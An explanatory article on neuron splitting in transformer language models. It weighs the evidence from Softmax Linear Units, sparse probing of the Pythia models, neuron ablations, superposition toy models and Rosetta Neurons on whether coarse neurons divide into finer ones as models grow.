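# Neuron splitting: how a feature held by one neuron can become several finer neurons in a larger model

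## What it means for a neuron to split

Neuron splitting is a pattern researchers have reported when comparing small language models with larger ones. A property of text that one neuron detects in the small model seems to be divided among several neurons in the larger one, each detecting a narrower version of it. The usual example is a neuron that fires on hexadecimal, the base-16 notation programmers use for colours and memory addresses. A larger model appears to have one neuron for the character "3" in hexadecimal and others for other characters. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Softmax Linear Units*. It matters to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a network's algorithms from its internal numbers, partly because labelled data made for testing one size of model may fit another size badly if larger models use more specific features (Gurnee, Nanda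 and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*).

### Neurons, features and superposition

The models in question are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, write the first half of the MLP as

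$$m = \phi(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}})$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers arriving for one token, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{in}}$ are learned weights and biases, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry by itself. A neuron is one entry of $m$. It has one activation per token, and it "fires" when that number is high. The smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, with 70 million parameters, has about 12,000 neurons; the largest, with 6.9 billion, has about 524,000.

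Single entries are worth looking at because of the function $\phi$. In the purely linear parts of a network, the choice of axes is arbitrary. One could multiply the list of numbers by any invertible matrix $M$ and the next set of weights by $M^{-1}$, and the model would behave identically even though every individual entry had changed. This doesn't work around $\phi$, which treats each entry separately and so gives a different result if the axes are rotated first. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that individual neurons mean something. Researchers still treat neurons as basic units of analysis, as in *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for writing explanations of them.

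A neuron might stand for a feature, but the definitions of "feature" are loose. Gurnee and colleagues mean a property of the input that most people would recognize, such as "this text is French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and write with one in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves count because vision models of every size above some minimum have neurons that detect them. Splitting doesn't fit this definition well. If splitting is real, "hexadecimal" has its own neuron in models of a certain size but not in bigger ones, so there would be a maximum model size for the dedicated neuron as well as a minimum.

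A monosemantic neuron fires for one feature, while a polysemantic neuron fires for several unrelated ones. For example, one polysemantic vision neuron responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. The distinction is fuzzy in practice. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, would probably still call a neuron monosemantic if it fired very strongly for one feature and weakly for several others.

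Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and the leading hypothesis for why they occur is superposition. A network may have use for many more features than it has neurons. It can represent each feature as a direction in activation space, with the directions nearly perpendicular to one another, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many such directions. The features then interfere slightly, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference stays low because most features are rare and seldom active at the same time.

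### The 2022 observation

*Softmax Linear Units*, published by Anthropic in June 2022, reported neuron splitting as a side observation. Its main subject was SoLU, a new activation function meant to produce neurons that people could understand. SoLU replaces a standard transformer's GeLU, which is roughly $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, with $x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$, so that large entries in a layer suppress smaller ones. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, while each entry of (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. SoLU therefore preserves a feature concentrated in one neuron and weakens one spread across many. To test whether this helped, some of the paper's authors spent a minute or two on each of several hundred neurons, without knowing which model it came from, and judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. The share that passed rose from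 about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in a model with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters.

Neuron splitting is the first of "a few more abstract patterns" that the authors noticed while browsing these models but said they had not investigated in detail. They had seen "several cases" and describe two. One is the hexadecimal neuron. The other is a neuron for tokens that occur in English but are German in context, which seemed to split into neurons for particular tokens, such as "die" (a German word for "the"). They did not count the cases or measure how well the finer neurons covered the coarse one. Nanda's glossary repeats the hexadecimal example and extends it to all sixteen characters, but Nanda was also an author of the 2022 paper, so the entry is better read as a restatement than as an independent observation.

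The model's architecture is one reason to be cautious about these examples. SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller, and the authors recovered the performance by adding a rescaling step, LayerNorm, after it. They later suspected that the rescaling lets suppressed features back in. One of them sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found that its weak activations were on unrelated text much more often after the rescaling than before it. A neuron that seems to detect only German "die" could also represent other features in this way.

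The second problem is how people interpret neurons. The evaluators saw the text on which a neuron fired hardest, but mostly did not see text on which it should have fired and didn't. As Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, a neuron could be firing on only a subset of the supposed pattern and the evaluators would have missed it. This is a minor problem for most purposes but a serious one for splitting, because the claim depends on one neuron being broad and the others narrow. The browsing that turned up splitting went a bit deeper than the quick ratings, but the authors said they did not have high confidence in most of their neuron theories.

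### Four conditions

Neither the 2022 paper nor the glossary gives criteria for a split. The four conditions below are a working definition, pieced together from the 2022 examples and from the later discussion by Gurnee and colleagues. Take a neuron in a small model that detects one feature (the parent) and a group of neurons in a larger model (the children), and run the same text through both models. The parent has split if:

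1. the children together fire wherever the parent fires;
2. each child fires on only part of the parent's tokens;
3. two children rarely fire on the same token;
4. no single neuron in the larger model still does the parent's whole job.

An ideal hexadecimal split would have sixteen children, each silent on the other fifteen characters, and no general hexadecimal neuron left over.

The first two conditions state what "split" means. The third is needed because a group of neurons can be interpreted in two ways. If it takes several neurons to predict that a name belongs to an athlete, Gurnee and colleagues note that these might be separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, or polysemantic neurons that hold a single feature in superposition. In the first case only one of them should fire on a given athlete's name, while in the second they have to fire together because only their sum stands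 out from the noise. Condition 4 reflects their account of text in capital letters, where a larger model might have a neuron for each reason to use capitals (an abbreviation, a constant in Python, shouting on the internet), which would make the coarse neuron unnecessary. They offered this as an illustration and did not report finding those neurons.

All four come in degrees. Activations are continuous, so someone has to choose the level that counts as firing, and "rarely" also needs a numerical cutoff. A Python constant can also be an abbreviation, so some overlap between child neurons is expected.

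### A match between two models

In neuron splitting, a "parent" neuron in a small model and its "child" neurons in a larger one are related only by a resemblance in behaviour. Researchers train the two models separately, each from its own random starting weights, so the child neurons do not descend from the parent. A neuron's position within its layer carries no information either, because one can shuffle the units in a layer, along with their outgoing weights, and get an equivalent network, as Li, Yosinski and colleagues point out in *Convergent Learning* (2015). Literal splitting does exist elsewhere in machine learning. *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures* (2019) describes a way to enlarge a network by replacing a neuron with slightly altered copies of itself.

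Researchers look for matching neurons by feeding both networks the same inputs and correlating the activations. Dravid and colleagues keep a pair of neurons only if each is the other's closest match, which by default yields one-to-one pairs. This method works for neurons that recur across models but is poor at detecting splits. Suppose a parent and its $n$ children are on/off units that fire rarely, and the children divide the parent's tokens equally. The correlation between the parent and any one child is then about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For sixteen hexadecimal children that is 0.25, weak enough to overlook, although the sum of the children would match the parent perfectly. The one-to-one rule would also pair at most one of the sixteen with the parent.

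A search for splits therefore has to let one neuron match several. Li and colleagues did this with image networks by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in another, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. On average, it took 4.7 units to predict one in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Their networks all had the same architecture and training images, and differed only in their random starting weights. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to cover human faces where another uses five. Uneven matches can therefore arise between networks of the same size. A convincing case of splitting would need to compare two small models with each other as a control, to show that the finer division comes with scale and is not just ordinary variation between training runs.

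### Cases that resemble a split

The hardest case for the definition is a polysemantic neuron whose features get separate neurons in a larger model. Say a small model has one neuron for both hexadecimal strings and cooking terms, and a larger model has a neuron for each. This meets all four conditions: the two new neurons cover the old one's firing, each takes part of it, they rarely fire together, and no neuron still responds to both. But it isn't a split, because the definition also requires the parent to detect *one* feature. Counting activations can't establish that, because it is a judgment about meaning. Gurnee and colleagues similarly call monosemanticity subtle, because it depends on what counts as one feature and what counts as a composition of related ones. For the German neuron from 2022, "tokens that look English but are German here" could be a single feature or a list of separate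 words that happen to share a neuron. The neuron's effect on the model's output might help decide, since a true parent would presumably push the next-word predictions in a similar direction wherever it fired.

Some neurons respond to several related things, such as a cutlery neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons. This neuron is not polysemantic in the usual sense, and it has not split either. It is a candidate parent, and becomes an actual one only if a larger model turns out to have separate neurons for knives, forks and spoons, and none for cutlery. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024), which sorts the text that excites a neuron into clusters, reports that neurons in GPT-2 Small quite often have multiple related but distinct behaviours.

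The opposite case is a group of narrow neurons with no known coarser neuron from which they split. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports numerous neurons tied to particular languages, including one described as firing on Arabic grammatical forms in religious or formal text, and no single neuron that controls the output language by itself. A larger model would look like this after a split, but also if no model of any size had ever had a coarse Arabic neuron. Controlling the language a model writes in is also different from detecting the language it reads. Researchers would need to examine a smaller model to find out whether there was a coarse neuron to split.

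New neurons can also appear because a larger model has room for rarer features. *Softmax Linear Units* describes separate neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. If the small model had no neuron that fired on Afrikaans, the Afrikaans neuron is new and fails the coverage condition, however much it resembles the German one. It can also be unclear which neuron split. The German "die" neuron could have come from a neuron for English-looking German words or from one for "die" in any foreign language, depending on which the small model had.

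Duplicates are easier to rule out in principle. Two neurons that both fire on all hexadecimal text fail the second and third conditions. Finding duplicates takes some care, because the usual tool, a sparse probe (a classifier that predicts a feature from a handful of neurons), may miss a redundant neuron that adds nothing to the prediction.

Finally, a larger model may keep its hexadecimal neuron and add sixteen finer ones. The fourth condition then fails, because the model has gained detail without losing the coarse neuron. This condition takes the most work to check, since the surviving neuron could be in any layer, and Elhage and colleagues report no search across layers for either of their examples. The best single neuron for detecting hexadecimal should do about as well in the large model as in the small one if the coarse neuron survives, and worse if it is gone. Gurnee and colleagues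 saw roughly this kind of drop for some features in the Pythia models, and offered splitting as part of the explanation.

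## What sparse probing found in the Pythia models

The drop appears in a comparison of seven Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. They range from 70 million parameters (12,288 neurons in 6 layers) to 6.9 billion (524,288 neurons in 32 layers). In every model, Gurnee and colleagues measured how few neurons it takes to recognize each of more than 100 features.

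### How the probes work

The features come in ten collections. Some are properties of a whole passage, such as its language, its programming language or the part of the training data it came from. Others are properties of a single token, such as its part of speech or whether it consists of digits. The collections also cover compound words like "social security", parts of LaTeX documents, and facts about people, such as their occupation. Gurnee and colleagues turned each feature into a yes-or-no question.

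For every model, layer and feature, they trained k-sparse probes. Such a probe answers "yes" when

$$\sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j + b > 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, the weights $w_j$ and $b$ are learned, and $S$ is a set of at most $k$ neurons. Checking every possible set would take far too long. For the comparison across model sizes they used adaptive thresholding instead: train a probe on many neurons, keep the ones with the largest weights, retrain on those, and repeat. This took them from $k = 256$ down to $k = 1$.

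They scored each probe on text it had not seen. Let TP be the number of correct "yes" answers, FP the number of wrong ones, and FN the number of times the probe missed the feature. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the probe detects. F1 is high only when both are high. For each model, Gurnee and colleagues took the best F1 in any layer and averaged it over the features in a collection. This slightly favours large models, since 32 layers offer more chances of a lucky score than 6, so a score that falls with size is a bit more convincing than one that rises.

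The way the researchers selected neurons could also hide a split. To save computing time, they considered only the 1,024 neurons per layer whose average activation differed most between text with the feature and text without it. That is half of a layer in the smallest model but one sixteenth in the largest. If a child neuron fires as strongly as its parent but on only a twentieth of the parent's tokens, its average difference is a twentieth as large, so the filter could discard it before probing starts.

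To probe for features of whole passages, such as their language, "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" averages each neuron's activation over the passage. A neuron that fires only on French nouns can then identify French passages about as well as one that fires on all French words. If a general French neuron split into neurons for nouns and verbs, the single-neuron probe's score might not drop at all. The paper later checks individual language neurons token by token, which reduces this problem for those neurons.

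### What changed with model size

On average, larger models represented features more sparsely, meaning that a probe needed fewer neurons to reach a given score. This was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. Part of speech and compound words barely changed, which surprised Gurnee and colleagues. The smallest models had the sparsest representations of some of the simplest plain-text features. Many individual features, however, stayed the same or changed with no obvious pattern. The paper does not count how many features behaved in each way.

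They think two processes are mainly responsible. One is the quantization model, from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. It treats a network's knowledge as a collection of discrete skills, which the network learns in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the $n$-th most useful skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and lacking a skill costs the same amount whenever it is needed. A model with room for the first $n$ skills then has an avoidable loss proportional to

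$$\sum_{i > n} i^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

which is a power law, like the one researchers observe when they make language models bigger. Applied to the probes, this would mean that even small models have learned parts of speech and common compound words, so these look much the same at every size. Rarer features, such as a person's occupation, get their own neuron only once the model is large enough.

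Later work supports parts of the quantization model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law of subtasks from a theory of the data, but proposes that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. If so, a neuron for a rare feature should improve steadily as models grow rather than appear all at once.

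The other process is neuron splitting. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a countervailing force because, after a split, a probe for the coarse feature needs more neurons to do equally well. They did not trace such a split for their example, text in capital letters. Because they labelled tokens by spelling alone, "NASA" and "MAX_SIZE" would both count as capitals, so the labels could not have separated abbreviations from Python constants.

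The plain-text result is what one would expect from splitting, but the scores alone can't show that splitting occurred, because splitting and the learning of new features can together explain almost any trend. As model size increases, a rising score could be explained by the model learning a new feature, a falling score by the feature splitting, and a flat score by neither happening or by the two effects cancelling out.

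### One score, two causes

A falling score is hard to interpret even for a single feature. Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens, 200 of them in capitals. A large model has three child neurons that fire on nothing but capitals and cover 100, 60 and 40 of these tokens. The best child has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

Adding the second child raises recall to 0.8 and F1 to 0.89. With all three, F1 is 1.

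Suppose instead that the model has one neuron that fires on all 200 capitalized tokens and on 200 others. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so its F1 is also 0.67. Swapping precision and recall doesn't change F1, so a neuron that is too narrow can get the same score as one that is too broad.

More neurons don't necessarily resolve this. If the second model had another broad neuron that fired on the same 200 capitalized tokens but on a different 200 others, only the capitalized tokens would activate both neurons, and a 2-sparse probe would classify every token correctly. F1 would rise with $k$ here too, although nothing had split. Researchers later used such a rise as a test for splitting in sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations using a large learned dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (2024) counts a feature as split when one extra dictionary unit raises F1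 by more than 0.03, and *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same threshold. For ordinary neurons, the same increase could equally come from superposition.

Very fine splits have a different problem, because each child covers too little of the feature to score well. A perfectly precise child that covers a share $r$ of the feature has an F1 of $2r/(1+r)$, which is about 0.12 for one of sixteen equal hexadecimal children. But in a comparison of selection methods, even randomly chosen neurons averaged an F1 of 0.57 in their best layer. So a 1-sparse probe would probably pick a broad, vaguely related neuron over any of the children, and someone who inspected only that neuron would miss the split.

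It helps to look at precision and recall separately, and at which neurons fire together. A feature may be a union of narrower features, as in a split, it may be in superposition, or it may be a composition, meaning the overlap of several broader features. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom a model could represent with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. They found single neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive.

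| How the model represents the feature | Precision of each neuron | Recall of each neuron | Neurons that fire on one example | What else they fire on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union of narrower features | High | Low | Usually one | Little |
| Superposition | Low | High | Several | Unrelated things |
| Composition of broader features | Low | High | All | One coherent category each |

Co-activation can distinguish a union from superposition, but distinguishing superposition from composition requires looking at what else the neurons respond to. Compound words are the clearest case of superposition in the study. Three neurons in the same layer fired on "social security" and also on many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated the phrase from nearly everything else. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, which is consistent with the table.

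Neurons that together look like a split athlete neuron can respond to much more than athletes. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to particular kinds of athlete, such as basketball or baseball players. When they averaged each neuron's activation over every token in the vocabulary, most turned out to respond to anything about a sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. The probes had missed this because their test set for kinds of athlete contained only athletes' names, so firing on other sports vocabulary could not count as an error. These neurons are poor candidates for children of an athlete neuron, since they fire on a lot of text that doesn't mention athletes. They could still be children of a general sports neuron, if a smaller model has one.

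Two neurons for verbs in the 6.9-billion-parameter model are better candidates. One had high precision and low recall for verbs. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. The other fired on every passive verb, along with neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Together they roughly divide up the verbs. But they are in different layers, so no single-layer probe could combine them, and Gurnee and colleagues do not report tracing them to a general verb neuron in a smaller model.

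Precision and recall also depend on the threshold at which a neuron counts as firing and on the examples researchers choose. One neuron scored above 0.95 for recognizing the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are rare in a random sample of text. A neuron can look specific in a probing experiment simply because the test set contains few of the other things it responds to.

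### Removing the French neuron

Probes show that a neuron carries information about a feature, but not that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this for some neurons by setting a neuron's activation to zero and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. Removing a single French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest.

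Splitting and redundancy would explain this equally well. If the larger model has separate neurons for different aspects of French, removing one damages only part of its ability to process French. If it has several neurons that do the same job, the others can still do that job when one is removed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to remove neurons in groups. After a split, removing each additional neuron should affect a different part of French text, whereas removing redundant neurons should do little damage until most of the group is gone.

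An even simpler explanation is that a single neuron could matter less in the largest model just because that model has so many more neurons. It has about 43 times as many as the smallest model, and removing one has an effect 40 times smaller, though the close match may be a coincidence.

Some evidence favours redundancy. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing individual neurons for facts about people hardly changed the models' ability to classify those people. They suggested that the model had either worked out the fact earlier or stored it redundantly. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable one attention layer, another can partly compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but noisy compensation for single attention heads across many kinds of text. Both results concern attention, so they don't show that the French neuron had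 a backup.

Removing a neuron also measures how much the model relies on it, and that reliance can change while the neuron keeps detecting the same thing. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) followed a neuron that responds to German text. The neuron appeared early in training, but the effect of removing it later grew from 0.4% to over 10%. So if removing a French neuron from a large model has little effect, the neuron may still be undivided, and the model may just not rely on it much.

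Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, repeated the French experiment on three Pythia models and saw the same decline. They took this as a hint that larger models rely less on monosemantic neurons, and proposed that this partly explains why larger models perform better. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute the trend. They point out that, by a measure based on neurons' weights, the 410-million-parameter Pythia looks more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion one looks less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. The measure is indirect. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it as a sign of superposition and caution that other things could produce the same weights. Still, the decline for French is weak evidence of a general loss of monosemantic neurons.

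The decline is not universal either. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) removed neurons that respond to particular roles in a sentence. Neurons for the agent (who did something) were important in small models but hurt performance in larger ones, while neurons for time stayed important at every size. If neurons mattered less only because there were more of them, both kinds should have become less important. Griffiths and Musolesi think larger models spread role information over more neurons, which could happen with or without splitting.

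### The test that is still missing

The study covers only the Pythia family, trained on one dataset, and it used early versions of the models that EleutherAI has since updated. Gurnee and colleagues thought it unlikely that their results were specific to Pythia but could not rule it out. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) offers some outside evidence that larger models have more specific neurons. It reports that the number of neurons that detect particular tokens grows with scale, as does the number that never fire. Splitting would increase the number of token detectors, but so would learning new words.

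The labels are a more basic limitation because people chose them. Many of the code neurons, for example, do not fire on comments inside code. If the labels count comments as Python, such a neuron will have lower recall, even if ignoring comments is exactly what the model's computation requires. If larger models draw such distinctions more often, their scores will fall even if no single neuron in a smaller model covered both parts of the labeled category.

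Gurnee and colleagues proposed a test that avoids human labels: predict the activation of a coarse neuron from the sum of a few finer ones. To compare two models, one could run both on the same text and fit

$$a_{\text{parent}}(t) \approx c + \sum_{j \in S} w_j\, b_j(t), \qquad |S| \le k$$

where $a_{\text{parent}}(t)$ is the small model's neuron at token $t$ and $b_j(t)$ are neurons in the larger model. If the coarse neuron has split into four, the fit should be poor with one neuron and good with four. The four should also fire on different tokens, because a good fit could otherwise come from superposition. Pythia is convenient for this, since all its models saw the same data in the same order.

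They did not run the test, and no one appears to have published it since. Both Li and colleagues and Dravid and colleagues compared neurons only between networks of the same or similar size.

In the closest recent experiment, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026, *Sparse Transformer*) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to fire at a time, which made the neurons unusually specific. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these wide layers. If the wide layer's neurons were finer versions of the narrow layer's, each narrow neuron would correspond to about eight wide ones. Instead, a typical narrow neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 wide ones. One narrow neuron combined wide neurons for body parts after "own" with wide neurons for expressions of time after "upon".

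This looks much more like superposition than like coarse neurons splitting into finer ones, although neurons in the wide layer that often fired together tended to share the same neurons in the narrow layer. However, the narrow layer learned by copying the wide one rather than from text, so a small model trained on its own might still develop the coarse neurons that splitting requires.

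## Whether superposition explains splitting, and how neurons change with scale

Even without a traced example, superposition gives a reason to expect coarse neurons to split as models grow. The argument, pieced together from the toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues and the discussion by Gurnee and colleagues, goes like this:

1. Text has more useful features than a model has neurons.
2. A small model must therefore ignore some features, store them in superposition, or merge related ones into a coarser feature.
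3. A larger model can give more features their own neurons.
4. Fine features (a "3" in hexadecimal) help predict the next token better than the coarse one (any hexadecimal character).
5. Once the fine features have neurons, the model no longer needs the coarse neuron, which disappears.

The last step is the weakest, and it is also the one that separates splitting from simply learning more detail.

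### More features than neurons

Features plausibly outnumber neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have learned facts about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens. Word combinations add many more features. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs. If only one pair in a thousand is worth recognizing, that is still 2.5 million features, compared with about 524,000 neurons in the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues probed.

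Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that such neurons can also arise when a layer has a dimension for every feature. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' directions, so both neurons respond to both features.

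Elhage and colleagues also leave open whether superposition would disappear in a large enough model. If it did, the model would no longer be short of neurons, so it wouldn't need to give up a coarse one to make room for finer ones.

### Why a small model would merge related features

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass a set of features through a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When two features tended to occur together, the networks gave them perpendicular directions if there was room, and neighbouring directions if there wasn't. With even less room, the two collapsed into one direction that represented their sum.

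The sum is a good compromise when features are correlated. Suppose $a$ and $b$ each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the network has one dimension for both. The variance of the normalized sum is

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \frac{1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.8}{2} = 1.8$$

which is 90% of the total variance of 2. The missing 10% is the difference between the features. Storing only $a$ and estimating $b$ from it would keep all of $a$ but only $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of $b$, or 82% overall.

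This possible explanation of coarse neurons fits the hexadecimal example badly, partly because of frequency. In an experiment with three correlated pairs of features, no pair collapsed when the features were active less than about 5% of the time, and the features stayed in superposition. All three pairs collapsed only above about 25%. Those thresholds come from one toy network, but hexadecimal characters surely make up much less than 5% of ordinary text.

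A bigger problem is that the hexadecimal characters are mutually exclusive, since one token can't be both "3" and "4". If each of $n$ mutually exclusive features is active with probability $p$, their normalized sum has variance $p - np^2$, while any direction that contrasts them has variance $p$. Preserving variance therefore means dropping the sum first. The toy networks placed mutually exclusive features in opposite directions instead of merging them. Gurnee and colleagues similarly note that only one word combination can occur at a time, so a few polysemantic neurons acting together can identify each one with little interference. A small model can therefore keep the sixteen characters apart without needing a neuron for each.

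So if small models do merge them, there must be another reason, most likely that they have similar effects on the output. The toy networks had to reconstruct every feature, whereas a language model only has to predict the next token. After any hexadecimal character, another one is likely, so treating them all alike may make the model's predictions only slightly worse. Suppose the ideal contributions of two characters to the next-token scores are vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8. A shared neuron can contribute only one vector. If that is their average, its squared error for each character is $(2 - 2 \times 0.8)/4 = 0.1$, the same 10% loss as before. This explanation could work even for features that never occur together, but neither Elhage and colleagues nor Gurnee and colleagues tested it.

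### Neurons that recur across models

The best evidence that more features get their own neurons in larger models comes from Dravid and colleagues, who studied "Rosetta Neurons", which behave alike in independently trained models. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of similar-sized models and counted the neurons that were each other's closest match. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

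The number of Rosetta Neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls by almost 80%. The matching method alone doesn't create this trend. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend, and scrambling the token order in one model left only 20 to 100 matched pairs. Vision models gave similar exponents, except for the DINOv3 family, whose training constrains the intermediate layers.

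Dravid and colleagues also found that the average Rosetta Neuron was more selective in larger models, while the selectivity of other neurons stayed near zero. They measured selectivity by comparing each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, to see whether the neuron strongly affected a few tokens and had little effect on the rest. A neuron's effect on the output is only indirect evidence about what it detects.

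The text that activates these neurons also changed with model size. For each Rosetta Neuron in the Pythia models, the researchers took the 20 passages that activated it most strongly. In larger models, more of these passages came from code and mathematics, relative to how common such text is, and fewer came from general prose and conversation. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the shift was not due to larger models being trained on more code. Randomly chosen other neurons showed no such shift.

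One Rosetta Neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia is specific to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages, with an F1 of 0.98. Another neuron in the same layer also seemed to respond to JavaScript but had no match in the other model. It scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection.

We would expect to find a JavaScript neuron if a general code neuron had split by language. But Dravid and colleagues did not look for a general code neuron in the smaller models, or check whether one remains in the larger one. Neurons this specific also don't require a very large model. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia that fires on the keyword "return" only in Go code.

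The shift towards code and mathematics could also come entirely from learning new features. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) proposes that in a small model, updates from common tasks undo what the model has learned about a rare task before the next examples arrive, while a larger model retains some of it. In one experiment, the researchers inserted $N$ examples of a task every $N$ batches, which kept the overall frequency the same. The model learned the task worse when the gaps were long. A larger model could acquire a JavaScript neuron because it forgets less between pieces of JavaScript, without a coarser neuron having split.

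### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law by treating clean representation as a limited resource. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature of rank $r$ has importance $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$. In the neuron that represents the feature best, this is the variance due to the feature divided by the variance due to everything else. A network with $N$ neurons then solves

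$$\max \sum_r r^{-\beta} \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a noisy feature helps more than polishing one that is already clean. The solution is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0$$

and zero for less important features, with a cutoff $r_0$ that grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. If a feature gets a Rosetta Neuron whenever its isolation passes a fixed threshold, the number of Rosetta Neurons also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The measured exponents correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

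For example, with $\beta = 2$, $\kappa = 1$ and a threshold of 3:

| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rank $r_0$ | 101 | 1,001 |
| Rosetta Neurons | about 50 | about 500 |
| Isolation of the 10th most important feature | 101 | about 10,000 |
| Isolation of the 200th most important feature | 0 | 24 |

A model with a hundred times as many neurons has ten times as many Rosetta Neurons. The 200th feature gets its own neuron for the first time in the larger model. This is the third step of the argument for splitting.

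The 10th feature is a problem for that argument, though, because its neuron was already clean and is even cleaner in the larger network. A coarse feature such as "hexadecimal" occurs at least as often as any of its parts, so it would probably rank above them. The capacity model then predicts that its neuron improves with scale, but splitting requires that neuron to disappear.

One possible solution is to treat the sixteen characters as the real features and "hexadecimal" as a mixture of them. A neuron that responds equally to all sixteen has an isolation of at most 1/15 for any one of them, so by this standard it is badly polysemantic. As the network grows, each character passes the threshold and gets its own neuron. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments depend on the level of detail. For example, a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the feature is "mammal"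 and two if the features are species.

This makes the two accounts compatible only with an extra assumption. In the capacity model, features that lack their own neurons mix differently in each network, so mixed neurons don't match across models. The model doesn't explain why sixteen related characters would end up together. If they did so in every small model, say because they affect the output in similar ways, the resulting neurons would match almost perfectly across models and count as Rosetta Neurons, even though under the theory they are mixtures. Some Rosetta Neurons in small models should then have no single counterpart in large ones, only a group of neurons that add up to them.

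### Whether monosemantic neurons become rarer

Another line of work seems to contradict Dravid and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found that removing a French neuron has less effect in larger models, and inferred that larger models rely less on monosemantic neurons. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) builds on this idea by trying to improve larger models by suppressing such neurons during pretraining. To check the trend, it scores 1,000 random neurons per model against a few coarse labels, in models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

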